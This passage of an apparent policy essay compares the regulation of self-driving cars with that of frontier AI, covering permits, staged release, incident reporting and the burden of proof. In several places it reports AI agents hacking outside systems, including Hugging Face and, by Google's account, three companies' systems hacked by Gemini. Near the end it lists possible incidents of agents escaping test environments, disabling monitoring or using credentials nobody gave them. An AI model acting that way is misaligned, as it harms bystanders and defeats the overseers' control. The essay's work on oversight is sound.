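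Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They criticise people who treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to make society more resilient and reform its institutions. The biology experts' forecasts support part of this view, because the safeguards that removed most of the added risk included screening by DNA companies. But a country can both screen DNA orders and test models before release, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

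Slowing American companies could also help Chinese ones catch up. Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, a ban on remote access from China to data centres, and better protection of model weights. His plan therefore depends on several policies working at once.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and say they will make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

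### Looser rules for automated vehicles

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that people let others die by demanding flawless machines while tolerating dangerous human drivers. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, begins with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and none crashed. The stalled cars made the news, while the roughly 115 Americans who die on the roads on an average day did not. (In 2025 the average was closer to 100.)

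Others draw similar conclusions from Waymo's record. Marc Hyden uses its injury figures in the R Street Institute's *The robots are here. One safely drove me around the block*. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

The evidence supports them for Waymo on city streets. If Waymo doubled its yearly mileage and every added mile replaced human driving in its cities, there would be about 620 fewer injury crashes a year, but at most about two fewer deaths. Saving tens of thousands of lives, as Slotkin hopes, would require automated vehicles to replace most human driving.

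It is less clear which rules governments should loosen. American federal law doesn't require proof of safety before launch, and no regulator has required the fourfold or fivefold improvement that survey respondents wanted. Slotkin is mainly concerned with public trust, which looser rules could damage. The case for loosening is strongest in cities and states that keep driverless taxis out, and weaker for California's freeway ban, because Waymo's good record comes from other roads.

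The power cut was also a more serious warning than Slotkin acknowledges. A stalled car can block an ambulance without appearing in crash statistics, and a fleet ten times as large could have sent ten times as many requests to the remote staff. A permit lets a regulator address these problems before the fleet grows.

### Changing both

Amodei took a position close to this in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would assess models trained with more than a certain amount of computation for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block models whose risks were unacceptable.

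For technologies that AI helps to create, however, he worries more about regulatory delay. His example is medicine, where a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations work. The same reasoning applies to robotaxis, which are an application of AI with large benefits and a measurable risk. The European vehicle rule already accepts simulation as evidence, so a regulator could shorten its review without accepting more deaths.

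This position applies the strictest scrutiny to the technology that could do the most harm and avoids delaying one that already appears to save lives. Its weakness is that regulators can't always separate AI models from their applications, as with cars that share a general-purpose model. A vehicle authority that relaxed its checks on such cars would rely on an AI regulator to find flaws in the model, and the United States doesn't have one yet. Governments that want to change both standards should therefore set up the AI checks before they remove any vehicle checks that might catch the same fault.

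### Keeping the difference because only one risk can be measured

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung come closest to defending the present difference between the standards, because in their GovAI paper they prefer capability thresholds until estimates of AI risk improve. A number in the European vehicle rule would also be of little use if road deaths were as hard to measure as the risk of an engineered epidemic.

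Touzet and colleagues reply that developers can still model uncertain risks, if only roughly. The British government's National Risk Register compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks by giving each a likelihood band and an impact band. A regulator could require frontier developers to use the same bands, which would at least show what a company means when it raises a risk from "very low" to "low".

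Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it smaller. If a regulator thinks a model's yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100, the average is about one in 200, and nearly all of that comes from the higher figure. Poor measurement is therefore a reason not to set a precise limit, but it isn't a reason against requiring prior approval.

A different defence of light regulation is that dangerous uses spread slowly anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work. Hospitals and carmakers do have reasons to wait until a system is reliable, but terrorists don't. A developer can also cause damage during its own tests, before any customer has adopted the model.

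### Whether vehicle law is really stricter

The transport engineer Steven Shladover gives reasons to doubt the contrast itself. His 2024 Scientific American essay, *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, calls for basic requirements that American federal law did not impose. Companies would have to report near misses as well as crashes, submit to audits of their safety management, and keep their vehicles out of conditions where they hadn't shown that the vehicles drive safely. A regulator would also have to approve their safety case before deployment.

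He was right about federal law, which still doesn't require that approval. But Europe does, and California has used its permits to restrict two companies. Even where vehicle law is as loose as AI law, the similarity doesn't justify either, because both could be too weak.

Shladover also wants driving software to meet much higher standards than the language models in desktop and phone apps, because driving endangers everyone who shares the road. He calculates that American drivers have a fatal crash about once every 3.6 million hours of driving and an injury crash about once every 61,000 hours. A person driving day and night would have one fatal crash every 411 years and one injury crash every seven years. Engineers struggle to make complex software that fails this rarely.

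The agent incidents of 2026 undermine his reason for the distinction, because they show that language models can now harm people and organisations that never chose to use them. Hugging Face and the Australian government were bystanders, much like a pedestrian near a robotaxi. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) adds that Google disclosed in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May.

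Shladover's comparison still holds for the products he named. A chatbot that gives a wrong date rarely hurts anyone, but a car that misses a pedestrian can kill her within seconds. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test with safety filters switched off, so it is weak evidence of how reliable an ordinary phone app needs to be. Amodei thinks the lack of injuries makes the incident easy to dismiss, even though more capable agents could turn a similar one into a catastrophe. His warning is a forecast, but it concerns what the agents could reach, which seems a better basis for a standard than whether the software drives a car or produces text.

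Some agents may need to be more reliable than human drivers. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents around the clock, and each attacks an outside system once every 61,000 hours, which is as often as a human driver has an injury crash. The agents would make about four attacks a day. Ten thousand people driving for as many hours would have as many injury crashes, but each crash would affect only a few people, while one cyberattack could disrupt a hospital system.

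### What AI regulators could borrow without a number

California's permits show how a regulator can restrict a dangerous activity, such as Waymo's freeway driving, without restricting the rest of the service. A regulator with similar power over AI could forbid a developer from running hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet, without shutting down its public chatbot. It couldn't approve every use of a general-purpose model in advance, but it could specify which tools and networks an agent may use.

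Someone would have to administer the permits. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before deployment. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is private but which most American brokerage firms must join and a federal agency supervises. An AI body without compulsory membership and supervision couldn't stop a company that ignored it.

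Staged release is harder to apply to frontier models than to self-driving cars. Waymo expanded city by city, so problems could appear while the fleet was small. A developer could likewise release a model to a small share of its users first, which should reveal faults that occur in ordinary use. But if 100 groups among a billion users would try to misuse the model, a random trial with a million users would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. To guard against misuse, it would be better to start with vetted users and keep the most dangerous abilities from everyone else until the safeguards had withstood determined attempts to break them. Publishing the weights should come last, because no later stage can correct a mistake.

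Incident reports could help with the lack of catastrophes to count. Shladover wants self-driving car companies to report hard braking and human takeovers as well as crashes. For AI, comparable incidents would include agents leaving their test environment, disabling monitoring or using credentials nobody gave them. AI companies should also report how many hours their agents ran, the equivalent of a robotaxi fleet's mileage. These reports could show whether a company's control over its agents was getting better or worse, but they couldn't establish the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how many such incidents correspond to one.

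Amodei's embedded evaluators could check these reports. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic has already given outsiders similar access.

The most important feature to borrow from the regulation of self-driving cars is that the developer bears the burden of proof. Waymo must show that its corrections work before it returns to California's freeways, but Amodei's principles would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, which could leave officials to prove the danger. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it increasingly is for biological weapons. The developer could then release the model if officials had to prove danger, but not if it had to prove safety itself.

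No developer can prove that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A regulator could instead state in advance which tests a model must pass, how much uncertainty in the results the regulator will accept, and what the developer must do if a test is inconclusive. California hasn't done this for Waymo. The regulator should also set itself a deadline for each decision, so that useful models aren't delayed indefinitely.
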